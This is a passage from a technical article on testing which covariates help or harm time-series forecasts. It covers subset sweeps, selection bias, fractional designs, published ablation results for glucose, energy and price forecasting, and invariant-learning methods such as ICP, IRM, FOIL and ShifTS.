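Testing every subset of five covariates requires 31 comparisons with the covariate-free model. Even if none of the covariates had any effect, testing each comparison at the 5% level would give one or two significant results on average. With 10 covariates, it would give about 51.

One solution is to test only the k average effects and use a stricter threshold, such as 1% for each of five covariates. Other tests compare the subsets themselves and account for the whole search. White's reality check and Hansen's later refinement of it test whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark. The *model confidence set* needs no benchmark. It repeatedly removes the worst model until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable, which leaves the operator with a list of subsets that could plausibly be the best. In the worked example, the list would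 probably include both A alone and the pair A and C.

If you choose the subset with the lowest test error, that error will tend to underestimate the subset's future error. Suppose 32 subsets all have a true error of 1.00, and their measured errors vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest measured error will be about 0.96 on average. With 1,024 subsets, it will be about 0.935. Real subsets share test days and many inputs, so their errors move together and the bias is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

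In the worked example, the operator can report that B made forecasts worse in the test period and decide to remove it. The operator can't then promise an error of 0.92, because they used that number in deciding to remove B. A fair estimate has to come from later data.

With enough history, the operator can set aside a final period before testing any subsets. The operator can also choose a subset again at every start date, using only the errors known by then, and score it on the period that follows. The average score estimates how well the selection procedure works, including the times it chooses badly. In the example, this procedure would have chosen all three covariates at first and dropped B only after its harm was visible in the errors.

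The same problem can affect a whole field. Rossi notes that when many researchers search the same data, some will find a predictive relationship that is a fluke. When it later fails, people may conclude that the world changed, although the relationship never existed.

### Cheaper designs for many covariates

A full sweep soon requires too many trainings, but you can learn most of the same things from several smaller designs. The simplest is to group the covariates and test every subset of the groups. Sorting ten covariates into weather, prices, calendar and industrial activity gives 16 subsets and 320 trainings, with the same seeds and start dates as before. If one group is harmful, the operator can sweep the covariates within it.

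Another design is to add each covariate to the empty model and remove each one from the full model. For 10 covariates, this takes 22 subsets, or 440 trainings. A large gap between a covariate's two effects is a sign that it interacts with others. In the worked example, B's effects of +0.15 and +0.05 would have been a reason to look more closely.

Engineers who test many factors at once often use a *fractional factorial design*, a carefully chosen part of all the combinations in which each factor is present half the time. With three covariates, half of the sweep could consist of the empty set and the three pairs. B's estimated effect is then the average error of the two pairs with B minus the average of the other two models:

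(1.07 + 1.05)/2 − (1.00 + 0.92)/2 = +0.10

This is exactly B's average effect in the full sweep, with half as many trainings. C's effect is also correct, at −0.05. But A's comes out as −0.03 instead of −0.08, because this design can't separate the effect of A from the interaction between B and C. Larger designs avoid this problem. For 10 covariates, a standard design with 32 subsets separates each covariate's own effect from all interactions between pairs, and needs 640 trainings instead of 20,480.

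Dropping the covariates that look weak in validation before testing subsets saves money, but it is risky. In the worked example, this would have removed C and kept B, the worst possible choice for the test period.

Training one model to work with any subset saves the most compute. *Exogenous Dropout* (2026) proposes a training method that drops each covariate with a fixed probability at every training step, removing its whole history and any known future values. The paper proposes this to protect against faulty or missing covariates, but it also makes it possible to test every subset with little compute. With 5 seeds and 4 start dates, the operator trains 20 models and runs each on all 1,024 subsets of 10 covariates. Because these models were trained with covariates missing, masking is much less likely to disrupt their forecasts.

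The method needs two changes for a sweep of covariate subsets. It replaces a missing covariate with zeros, which the model could mistake for real values, so the operator should add inputs that mark which covariates are present. It also scales up the remaining covariates during training to compensate for the missing ones, and leaving that step out is simpler.

The results are still approximate, because one model has to learn 1,024 forecasting tasks and may do each of them less well than a model trained for that task alone. The operator can check this by training separate models for a few important subsets, including the empty one, the full one and those that rank highest in the sweep.

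## What covariate ablations have found

Many studies report that covariates improved a forecast, and a few report that they made one worse. Hardly any show whether a shift was responsible, because that requires measuring the covariate's effect both on held-out data from the training years and in the test period, and most studies publish only the test result. Few studies also test every subset of their covariates. The clearest published example of such a test covers two covariates. Studies with more covariates usually add them one at a time, in selected combinations or all at once.

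### A full sweep over two covariates

*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) trained four versions of each of five models to forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. One version used only past glucose readings, one added the carbohydrates people recorded eating, one added insulin doses, and one added both.

The sweep includes 20 comparisons of a model with and without one covariate. Adding the covariate reduced the root mean squared error of 30-minute-ahead forecasts in all 20. The benchmark also reports the mean absolute relative difference, which averages each error as a percentage of the true glucose level. Adding carbohydrate data to an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, made its forecasts worse by that measure.

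| LSTM inputs | Root mean squared error (mg/dL) | Mean absolute relative difference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 20.59 | 11.08 |
| Glucose, carbohydrates | 20.46 | 11.46 |
| Glucose, insulin | 20.16 | 10.82 |
| Glucose, carbohydrates, insulin | 20.06 | 10.89 |

Averaged over the two comparisons, adding carbohydrate records lowered the squared-error measure by about 0.12 and raised the relative-error measure by about 0.23. The two measures can disagree because a miss of 20 mg/dL is a 33% error when the true glucose level is 60 mg/dL and a 10% error when it is 200. The carbohydrate records probably prevented some large misses after meals but made the forecasts worse at lower glucose levels, where mistakes are more dangerous.

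This harm is not evidence of a shift over time, because about two-thirds of the test set comes from people who were not in the training data. The rest comes from later records of people who were. The quality of the records could explain the result just as well. Pumps report insulin every five minutes, but people log meals by hand a few times a day at most. Jeffries and colleagues filled the gaps between meals with zeros, so a zero can mean that someone ate and didn't log it. They also published only the best tuned version of each model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

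In MetaboNet-Bench, adding meals and insulin doses as covariates helped larger models more. Adding both lowered the root mean squared error by 0.66 for UniTS, the largest network in the sweep, but by only 0.13 for ridge regression. Rubin-Falcone and colleagues found the reverse with similar covariates, which harmed the larger version of their network. MetaboNet-Bench combines many public datasets, and a large network may need that much data to learn from the covariates without overfitting.

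### Weather and calendar covariates

Weather is the most common covariate in energy forecasting, and it usually helps. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) compares day-ahead forecasts with and without weather covariates. The covariates clearly improved the foundation models' solar and wind power forecasts, as expected, since yesterday's solar output contains little information about tomorrow's clouds. For electricity demand, the gain in normalised mean absolute error was typically only 0.1% to 0.3%. An LSTM and a convolutional network gained little or nothing from the same covariates. The paper attributes the LSTM's result to its need to compress all its inputs into one internal state, which dilutes the weather information.

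*A Deep Learning Framework for Heat Demand Forecasting using Time-Frequency Representations* (2026) comes closer to a sweep because it adds weather features to a consumption-only model both singly and in various combinations. Adding any single temperature feature substantially improved the forecasts in all three regions the paper covers.

Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, found the opposite in 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The study ran seven forecasters with and without the recorded weather for the days they had to predict. Errors are mean absolute errors over the first seven days, scaled by the error of a simple weekly forecast in the earlier data. The last column gives the share of homes where the weather version had the better probabilistic forecast.

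| Model | Without weather | With weather | Homes where weather helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.698 | 0.701 | 47% |
| Ensemble | 0.674 | 0.679 | 26% |
| DeepAR (neural network) | 0.702 | 0.713 | 16% |
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 0.673 | 0.689 | 11% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.688 | 0.701 | 8% |
| TFT (neural network) | 0.722 | 0.781 | 0% |
| N-HiTS (neural network) | 0.691 | 0.770 | 0% |

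All seven models did worse with weather, and N-HiTS and TFT worsened by several times the variation between training runs. Neupane found an explanation in the temperature data that does not require a change in how household demand responds to temperature. On 68% of dates, at least one temperature value also appears on two or more other dates. The daily averages have eight or more decimal places, so independent measurements should almost never match. The repeats form three blocks of about a year each, which suggests that someone filled gaps in the record with copies of a single year. The last block covers almost the whole test period.

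If so, the models received another year's weather for the days they were forecasting. The relationship between demand and *recorded* temperature would then have changed even if people heated their homes exactly as before. Neupane planned to check this by scoring days with sound and suspect weather separately, but only one date in the test period had sound weather data. The data's owners have not confirmed the copying. Two of the three suspect blocks also fall mainly in the training years, so the models may never have learned the true relationship.

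The scores weakly suggest a shift rather than ordinary overfitting. In the validation period, which falls mostly in a stretch without repeated values, the best LightGBM model scored 0.764 with weather and 0.767 without it. In the test period the order reversed. But the differences are tiny, and the validation scores are for 30-day forecasts, while those in the table are for seven-day forecasts.

The effect of weather also seemed to depend on the horizon. Relative to the weekly forecast, the ensemble with weather had a higher error than the ensemble without it one day ahead (0.763 versus 0.754), but a slightly lower error over 30 days (0.797 versus 0.799). This is weak evidence, since the weather ensemble also contained an extra model. Real weather might help more at longer horizons, where recent demand is a poorer guide, but weather forecasts are not reliable 30 days ahead.

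A covariate can also add nothing because the model already has the same information. *Spatio-temporal modelling of dengue counts in the Central Valley of Costa Rica* reports that smooth seasonal curves explained dengue cases better than rainfall and temperature did, although both affect the disease. The four municipalities have similar annual cycles, so a curve fitted to the time of year captures most of what the climate data could add. Errors in the weekly climate measurements and varying delays before the climate affects cases make the climate data even less useful.

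Calendar covariates avoid most of these problems. Their values are exact, and every hour and weekday appears many times in the training data, so they can't leave their training range. Moretti and colleagues compared five models with and without them on four datasets, forecasting 96 steps ahead. The covariates lowered the mean squared error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. On solar power, for example, a linear model's error fell from 0.285 to 0.246. One comparison was a tie, and in the other two the covariates raised the error by less than the variation between runs. Few published covariates are this close to harmless, but the benefit still varied. On road traffic, calendar covariates cut one transformer's error from 0.479 to 0.417, while another, Crossformer, did not improve.

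### Covariates in foundation models

In *t0*, Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha, the smaller of their two models, with and without covariates on the 42 fev-bench tasks that include them. They measured skill, the percentage by which a model's typical error is below that of a forecast that repeats the last season.

| Covariates | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
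| Known-future | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 19 |
| Past only | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 9 |

For the known-future tasks, the higher skill means that the typical error fell by about 10%, but the change varied widely between tasks. Forecasts of demand and of wind and solar generation cut the error on German electricity prices by 51%. Planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error on sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann by 43%. But covariates raised the error on 11 of the 30 tasks, and weather covariates raised it by 15% on one 15-minute electricity series. If covariates were as likely to hurt as to help, 19 or more of 30 independent tasks would improve about one time in ten. The average gain therefore comes mainly from large improvements on some tasks, and a user with a new task can't be confident that covariates will help.

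The German price task also shows how much a covariate's timing matters. When Meyer and colleagues shifted the demand and generation forecasts by 16 hours, the error roughly doubled, which cancelled nearly all the benefit of including them. Shuffling the hours raised the error less than removing the covariates did, because the shuffled values still indicated the general level of demand and generation. A covariate with a mistaken time zone or an unnoticed delay could therefore look useless in an ablation.

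A better model of the target's own history can improve forecasts as much as covariates do. TiRex, a foundation model that ignores covariates, won 68.4% of its comparisons with other models on these 42 tasks, while t0-alpha won 62.8% with the covariates.

Pan and Ezzat ran a similar test on electricity prices, using a dataset they compiled from GridStatus, a data service for electricity grids. The data cover 2022 to 2025, with 2025 as the test year. They gave four foundation models load, solar generation, and the prices of gas and other fuels together.

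| Model | Mean absolute error, without | With | Root mean squared error, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 4.698 | 4.105 | 6.811 | 5.719 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.320 | 4.521 | 7.648 | 6.502 |
| Toto 1.0 | 4.960 | 4.935 | 7.223 | 7.140 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 4.972 | 4.982 | 7.235 | 6.931 |

Covariates cut the mean absolute error of Chronos-2 by 13% and that of TabPFN-TS by 15%, but hardly changed that of the other two models. TimesFM's mean absolute error rose very slightly while its root mean squared error fell by 4%, so the covariates seem to have reduced its largest errors and made many ordinary forecasts a little worse.

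Pan and Ezzat compared versions with and without covariates only for the foundation models. They trained their other models on data from 2022 to 2024, but did not train the foundation models on the data at all. The foundation models therefore had no coefficients fitted to the 2022 energy crisis, so the comparison does not test whether relationships from 2022 to 2024 still held in 2025. Because Pan and Ezzat tested all the covariates together, one could also have made the forecasts worse despite the overall gain, as in the earlier worked example.

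When covariates do make a foundation model worse, the model may simply be bad at using them. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, built tasks in which no relationship shift was possible. In one, they computed the target from three real series:

target = √traffic + electricity − solar²

They then gave each model all three series as covariates, including their values over the forecast period. A model that inferred the formula could forecast perfectly. The table gives mean squared errors, scaled by the variation in each window.

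| Lookback and horizon (hours) | Chronos-2, without | With | TabPFN-TS, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,344 and 336 | 0.1880 | 0.1940 | 0.2375 | 0.0008 |
| 672 and 168 | 0.1860 | 0.1905 | 0.2106 | 0.0013 |
| 168 and 24 | 0.1861 | 0.1999 | 0.3608 | 0.0010 |
| 24 and 24 | 0.5580 | 0.5625 | 1.6802 | 0.1160 |

TabPFN-TS forecast almost perfectly in all but the shortest window. Chronos-2 got slightly worse in every setting, even though a fixed formula determined the target exactly from the covariates. Chronos-2 does use covariates. When Berthelier and colleagues gave it the target itself as a covariate, its error on electricity data fell from 0.2037 to 0.0085 with the longest window, but only from 1.37 to 1.03 with a 24-hour window.

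These tasks favour TabPFN-TS, because the target at each hour depends only on the covariates at that hour. When Berthelier and colleagues made the target depend increasingly on its own previous value, Chronos-2 matched TabPFN-TS and then often beat it. Chronos-2 also has the higher skill score on the fev-bench tasks with covariates, 47.0 against 42.5. A covariate can therefore fail in one foundation model and work in another on the same data, so someone who suspects a shift should try a second model before blaming the covariate.

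### When dropping a covariate would be costly

A covariate that looks useless in calm years can become essential in a crisis. *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons with econometric electricity price forecasting models* (2024) reports that German electricity prices stayed around 40 euros per megawatt-hour until late 2021, rose above 800 in 2022, and have averaged slightly below 100 since 2023. Gas, coal, oil and carbon prices followed a similar pattern.

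*Statistical electricity price forecasting* (2023) omits fuel prices from its inputs, partly because the data are not freely available and partly because fuel prices usually change slowly, so recent electricity prices already reflect them. It cites an experiment in which an automatic selection method discarded fuel prices when it had many other inputs. But the paper's test period overlapped with the gas crisis, and it acknowledges that gas prices might have made its forecasts more accurate then.

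How much a covariate improves forecasts can change even when its effect on the target stays the same. Suppose a gas plant sets the electricity price and burns two megawatt-hours of gas for each megawatt-hour of electricity, so a gas price increase of 1 euro adds 2 euros to the electricity price. A model that uses yesterday's electricity price but not the gas price misses only the change in the gas price since then. If that change has a standard deviation of 0.5 euros, leaving out the gas price adds (2 × 0.5)² = 1 to the mean squared error. If the standard deviation rises to 10 euros, it adds 400. An ablation on years with small daily changes in the gas price would have shown that the covariate hardly mattered.

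In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Ben Amor and Ziel (2025) combine a linear model with neural networks and refit the combined model repeatedly on recent data. The table shows some of the linear part's coefficients, estimated from German data before they trained it together with the networks. All variables are measured in standard deviations.

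| Date | Gas price | Forecast demand | Forecast wind power |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 0.424 | 0.298 | −0.373 |
| July 2022 | 0.318 | 0.256 | −0.482 |
| July 2023 | 0.014 | 0.439 | −0.513 |
| July 2024 | −0.069 | 0.275 | −0.601 |
| January 2025 | 0.081 | 0.334 | −0.582 |

In January 2022, gas had the largest coefficient of any input in the model, but by July 2023 its coefficient had fallen to 3% of that value. An operator who dropped gas because it had been unimportant before the crisis would probably have made less accurate forecasts in 2022. For an operator still using a model trained in January 2022 without refitting it, including gas could have made forecasts worse by July 2023, because the coefficient was then far below half its earlier value, the break-even point between keeping gas and dropping it.

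The break-even rule applies only roughly here. Gas, coal, oil and carbon prices move together, so the model can attribute the effect of one to another, and Ben Amor and Ziel think this explains the occasional changes of sign. Each estimate also comes from a window of past data, so it lags behind the market, and the standard deviations changed as prices became more volatile. The estimates support keeping gas available to the model, but even a large coefficient doesn't show whether removing gas would have raised the error, or by how much, because recent electricity prices could have replaced part of it.

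### Other series as covariates

Many forecasting datasets contain hundreds of related series, called channels, such as the electricity demand of 321 customers. A *channel-dependent* model uses all the channels to forecast each one, so every other customer's demand serves as a past covariate. A *channel-independent* model forecasts each customer's demand from that customer's own history, usually with the same parameters for every customer. Comparing the two is therefore a covariate ablation that adds or removes hundreds of covariates at once.

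Han, Ye and Zhan compared channel-independent and channel-dependent models in *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (2023) and found that the channel-independent ones usually had lower test errors, often by a wide margin. They concluded that channel-dependent models can represent more but are less robust when the distribution drifts. One possible reason is that a shared model fits the average behaviour of all the channels. If some customers' habits change in one direction and others' in another, the average changes less than individual habits do.

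However, it is hard to separate robustness to shift from the effect of having fewer parameters. With a 96-hour lookback, a linear channel-dependent model needs 321 × 96 = 30,816 coefficients to forecast one hour for one customer. A channel-independent model needs only 96 and can estimate them using data from all 321 customers, so it should do better on limited data even without a shift. Moretti and colleagues similarly argue that channel-independent models have a clear advantage in these comparisons because they use their training data more efficiently.

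The measured benefit of cross-channel links also depends partly on the length of the lookback window, which is unrelated to distribution shift. Abdelmalak and colleagues, in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025), found that current models usually don't need these links on the standard benchmarks once the lookback is well chosen, but that the links did help on more complex data. A window of 96 hours covers only four days, so a model forecasting a Monday may not see the previous Monday. Other channels may then provide information about the weekly pattern that a two-week window would have provided directly.

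Moretti and colleagues tested the links between channels more directly in iTransformer, a forecaster that connects them through attention. They replaced the attention step with a simple layer that processes each channel separately and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Dataset | Mean squared error with links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.148 | 0.149 |
| Weather | 0.171 | 0.171 |
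| Traffic | 0.393 | 0.390 |
| Solar | 0.208 | 0.194 |

Removing the links between channels made little difference on three datasets and cut the error on solar power by 7%. But TimeBridge benefited from linking the road sensors, even with its much longer lookback, so a long window doesn't always make the other channels redundant. The way a model connects its channels probably matters as much as whether it connects them at all.

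None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shift, which would take the same comparison on held-out blocks from the training years.

### Economic predictors that come and go

Economists have also found that adding predictors can make forecasts worse. *Does IFRS information on tax loss carryforwards and negative performance improve predictions of earnings and cash flows?* adds different items from company accounts to a baseline model. Information about poor past performance significantly reduced error, by 2.2% to 5.4%. Adding tax losses that companies had not recognised as an asset then significantly increased error in five of eight tests. A model with every variable was also significantly worse for all the earnings forecasts. The study does not test every subset of predictors, and overfitting could explain its results as easily as a change in what the accounts mean.

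Some studies follow the same predictors through several periods to test whether they keep working. In *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (2003), Stock and Watson tested up to 38 indicators, mostly asset prices such as interest rates and share prices, in seven countries over up to 41 years. Some indicators predicted growth or inflation in some countries and some periods, but an indicator's success in one period seemed unrelated to its success in the next.

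Welch and Goyal reached a similar conclusion about the stock market in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008). They re-examined the variables researchers had proposed for predicting how much more shares would earn than safe assets. Most had predicted poorly for decades, and the models built on them were unstable. An investor with only the information available at the time would not have profited from using these models.

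The economy may have changed in these cases, for instance because a central bank adopted a new policy, or the predictors may have been flukes of the kind Rossi warns about. Data from the later period alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a relationship that has ended and one that never existed both leave a coefficient near zero. Either way, a predictor's record in the last test period is little help in deciding whether to include it in the next.

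## Learning relationships that hold across periods

If a covariate's record in one period is a poor guide to the next, a forecaster can look at several periods. A relationship that stayed the same while conditions changed seems more likely to hold through the next change than one observed only under constant conditions. Methods based on this idea divide past data into *environments*, which are stretches of time or data sources that each follow one distribution, and look for relationships that hold in all of them.

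### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) in 2016. For every subset S of the covariates, it tests the hypothesis that

P_e(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment e

where X_S stands for the covariates in S. It accepts the subsets for which the data don't contradict this hypothesis, then keeps only the covariates that all the accepted subsets share.

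Under certain assumptions, those shared covariates must be causes of the target. The operator must have recorded all the causes, and they must determine the target in the same way in every environment. No unrecorded variable may affect both the target and the covariates, and whatever distinguishes the environments must not affect the target directly. The full set of causes then satisfies the hypothesis. If the test accepts this set, any covariate that all the accepted subsets share must belong to it. A test with a 5% error rate therefore gives a list without false causes at least 95% of the time. With little data, the test may also accept some unstable subsets, but this can only shorten the list.

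Suppose the operator has data from two winters, and that cold weather drives both demand and the gas price:

demand = cold + noise

gas price = cold + other noise

All values are deviations from the first winter's averages. In that winter, cold and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1. The second winter is colder by 2 on average, and a pipeline problem raises the variance of the gas price's own noise from 1 to 9. The table shows the results of regressing demand on each subset.

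| Covariates | First winter | Second winter | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average demand 0 | Average demand 2 | No |
| Gas price | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.1 | No |
| Cold | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Yes |
| Cold and gas price | Slopes 1 and 0 | Slopes 1 and 0 | Yes |

The two stable subsets share only cold, so ICP keeps cold and drops the gas price.

If the second winter had been no colder than the first, demand would have had the same distribution in both, and the empty subset would have passed too. The accepted subsets would then have had no covariates in common, so ICP would have returned none. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that in practice ICP often returns none or very few of the causes, for instance because the environments are too alike.

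ICP examines the same 2^k subsets as a subset sweep, but it tests whether each relationship is stable instead of measuring how well each subset forecasts, and even a perfectly stable subset can forecast badly.

Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters later adapted ICP to sequential data, where nobody has labelled the environments. The hypothesis becomes that one regression describes the whole record:

Y_t = b·X_(S,t) + noise_t, with the same b and the same noise distribution at every time t

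The inputs can include past values of the target and the covariates. The test fits this regression to all the data and checks whether the mean or variance of the errors differs between stretches of time. If the slope for the gas price fell from 0.5 to 0.1 halfway through the record, a single slope would fit one half worse than the other.

### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP chooses among recorded covariates, which suits a linear model with a handful of inputs. A neural network computes its own features from the inputs, and any of these may be unstable. In 2019, Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) for this case. It looks for features Φ and a final layer w that

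minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best final layer for Φ in every environment e

R_e is the model's average error in environment e. This condition is hard to enforce during training, so the practical version replaces the final layer with a multiplier fixed at 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if making all the forecasts in an environment slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error there. In the two-winter example, a forecast of 1 times cold has no penalty, but a forecast of any nonzero multiple of the gas price does, because the best multiple differs between the winters. λ sets how much stability counts compared with accuracy. If it is too high, the model may learn very little, since always forecasting zero also has no penalty.

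Related methods include risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between environments, and GroupDRO, which trains the model to reduce its error in whichever environment it currently forecasts worst.

### Why forecasting is hard for these methods

Forecasting data rarely come divided into environments, so someone has to decide where to split the operator's continuous record. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*, cut the training period into 2 to 10 equal segments when they tested IRM and similar methods on forecasting. Equal segments can easily hide a change. If a pipeline closed from October to March and a boundary falls at the end of December, the segments on either side each contain half of the closure, and the gas price may look equally useful for forecasting in both.

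Important drivers of the target, such as the growth in heat pumps, also go unrecorded and can change P(Y | X) from one environment to the next. Sometimes this leaves no stable subset. In the proxy example from Zuo and Wang, the forecaster records one cause, C₂, and the proxy X, but not the other cause, C₁. If C₁ averages μ in an environment, the best forecast there is C₂ + μ from C₂ alone and (3C₂ + X + μ)/2 from both covariates. Both forecasts change with μ, so a strict test rejects every subset, including the one that contains only C₂, a true cause.

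A relationship that held throughout the training period also looks invariant, whether or not it will last. If the pipeline had worked normally in both winters and the winters had been equally cold, all four subsets in the table would have passed. More winters of the same kind would not have helped. As Kostin and colleagues point out, data from the training environments alone, however plentiful, cannot show that a relationship will hold in a new one. Showing that also requires knowing what causes what and which mechanisms might change. Knowing the causes isn't enough, because a cause can lose its effect, as temperature does when households insulate their homes.

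### FOIL

Liu and colleagues designed the FOIL method to handle unrecorded drivers and missing environment labels. It works with any neural forecaster and changes only how the forecaster trains.

FOIL assumes that the unrecorded drivers, Z, stretch or shift the target over a whole horizon without changing its shape:

Y = α(Z)·Y_suf + β(Z)

Here Y_suf is the part of the target that the inputs can determine. FOIL therefore uses a *surrogate loss* that doesn't depend on the level or spread of each horizon. It rescales the forecast and the actual values, each by its own mean and standard deviation, and takes the mean squared difference, which equals 2 − 2·(correlation between forecast and actual values). If the model forecasts 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 megawatts and demand is 1,300, 1,500 and 1,700, the surrogate loss is zero. RevIN can't remove the horizon's level and spread in this way because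 it takes the mean and standard deviation from the lookback window, before the unrecorded drivers have had their effect.

To infer environments, FOIL gives each training window a random label and adds a separate output layer for each environment to the forecaster. It then repeats three steps:

1. Train each output layer on the windows with its label.
2. Relabel each window according to which output layer forecasts it with the lowest surrogate loss.
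3. Replace each window's label with the most common label among its neighbours in time.

The last step, *label propagation*, prevents a single odd day from causing a switch between environments. In the operator's case, one output layer might specialise in weeks with normal gas supply and another in weeks with a shortage.

FOIL alternates these steps with training the forecaster itself to minimise

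(average surrogate loss across environments) + λ₁·(ordinary error) + λ₂·(variance of the surrogate loss between environments)

The model learns the right level from the ordinary error, and the variance term is the REx penalty. Users keep only the main forecaster and discard the extra output layers.

The variance term compares the sizes of errors, so it compares relationships only indirectly. Two environments can share the same relationship but differ in noise, and the penalty would then push the model to change a relationship that holds in both.

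Liu and colleagues tested FOIL on exchange rates, the weekly share of patients with influenza-like illness, and two sets of power transformer data. The table gives mean squared errors for Informer, an early transformer forecaster, trained with several methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | RevIN | IRM and RevIN | FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.782 | 0.716 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.136 |
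| Influenza | 3.974 | 3.608 | 1.350 | 1.328 | 1.047 |
| ETTh1 | 0.965 | 0.495 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| ETTh2 | 3.070 | 2.910 | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.210 |

FOIL includes RevIN, which alone achieves about 90% to 99% of FOIL's improvement over ordinary training, so RevIN is the fairer comparison. FOIL's errors are 11% to 22% lower than RevIN's. With PatchTST, a newer forecaster that already normalises its windows, FOIL lowered the error by 31% on exchange rates, 27% on influenza, and 10% and 11% on the transformer data. Liu and colleagues attribute the large gain on influenza to the severe shift in its test period, which includes the COVID-19 pandemic.

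It isn't clear how much of this comes from finding stable relationships. Removing the surrogate loss worsened the forecasts most. Using a single environment, which switches off the search for stable relationships, gave better forecasts than inferring environments without label propagation. When FOIL inferred two environments in the influenza data, one contained mostly winters and the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the other mostly summers. This division is sensible, but seasons recur every year, and a model that has the date can account for them. The experiments also didn't include a model without covariates, so the results can't show whether FOIL stopped any covariate from harming the forecasts.

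### ShifTS and its attention mask

Three members of the same team, Zhao and colleagues, later developed ShifTS, which doesn't use environments. They argue that a covariate's relationship with the target can look unstable because the model receives only the covariate's past values. For example, next week's demand depends on next week's temperature, which last week's temperature doesn't reliably predict.

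With a lookback of 28 days and a horizon of 7, ShifTS would handle temperature as follows:

1. During training, join the temperatures from the lookback and the horizon into one series of 35 days, and cut it into every possible run of seven days. This gives 29 slices, the last of which is the forecast week itself.
2. Give each slice a learned weight, set the below-average weights to zero, and rescale the rest to add up to one. These weights are the *soft attention mask*, and they are the same for every training window.
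3. Add up the weighted slices to get a seven-day series, the *surrogate covariate*.
4. Train the forecaster to predict both demand and the surrogate covariate from the lookback alone.
5. Use a small network to turn the predicted surrogate covariate into a correction to the demand forecast.

ShifTS needs the future temperatures only in training, when they are already on record. It applies RevIN before and after these steps.

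Zhao and colleagues compared ShifTS with other methods using the forecaster Crossformer. The mean squared errors are averages over four horizons.

| Method | Influenza | Exchange rates | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| IRM and RevIN | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
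| SAN | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| FOIL | 0.735 | 0.497 | 0.081 | 0.206 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

Again, most of the improvement comes from normalisation. ShifTS's error is lower than RevIN's by 18% on influenza, 11% and 5% on the transformer data, and 1% on exchange rates. SAN, which only normalises, does better than ShifTS on exchange rates, and using SAN within ShifTS lowers SAN's error there by only 2%. FOIL does worse than RevIN on exchange rates in these tests, although it did better in its own tests with a different forecaster.

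ShifTS lowered iTransformer's average error on six datasets by 5% to 15%, even though iTransformer already normalises its windows. Zhao and colleagues left out the traffic, electricity and weather datasets because their distributions hardly shift.

### Can the mask recognise a stable relationship?

A fixed set of weights shows only what works best over the training period as a whole, so a high weight doesn't establish that a slice is an invariant pattern. Zhao and colleagues regard the slices with high weights as invariant because the same weights apply to every training window.

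Suppose two independent slices each have a variance of 1. The first has a coefficient of 0.8 in the first half of training and 0 in the second. The second has a coefficient of 0.3 throughout. Over the whole training period, the best fixed coefficient for the first slice is 0.4, which lowers the mean squared error by 0.16. The stable slice lowers it by only 0.09, so a mask trained for accuracy would give more weight to the unstable slice. If the first slice's coefficient stays at 0 in the test period, using that slice adds 0.16 to the error, while using the stable slice would lower the error by 0.09. Only comparing the two halves of training would reveal which slice is stable, and ShifTS does not compare them.

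The published algorithm doesn't directly train the mask to improve forecasts of the target either. The mask affects only the part of the loss that measures how well the model predicts the surrogate covariate, so the target influences the mask only through the forecaster that predicts both. This could favour slices that are easy to predict. For example, when the lookback and horizon are both 96 steps long, the first slice is the lookback itself, which the model could copy.

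The mask also cannot remove a covariate, because each covariate's weights add up to one. It only selects which lags of the gas price to use, so the small network that makes the correction has to learn whether to use the gas price at all.

A simpler explanation for the gains is that predicting future covariates helps a model forecast the target. Zhao and colleagues found that the gains were largest where the covariates and the target shared the most information during the forecast period. This result fits the simpler explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that the model learned stable relationships.

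### Choosing covariates to suit the conditions

ICP and IRM try to exclude any relationship that varies, so they would also discard a proxy that is useful most of the time. The method that Zuo and Wang propose, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), instead learns from past environments when to use which subset:

1. Train one model for each subset of covariates on the data from all past environments.
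2. Measure each model's error in each environment.
3. Summarise the covariates in each environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
4. Train a selector, such as a decision tree, to choose a subset with a low error from the summary alone.

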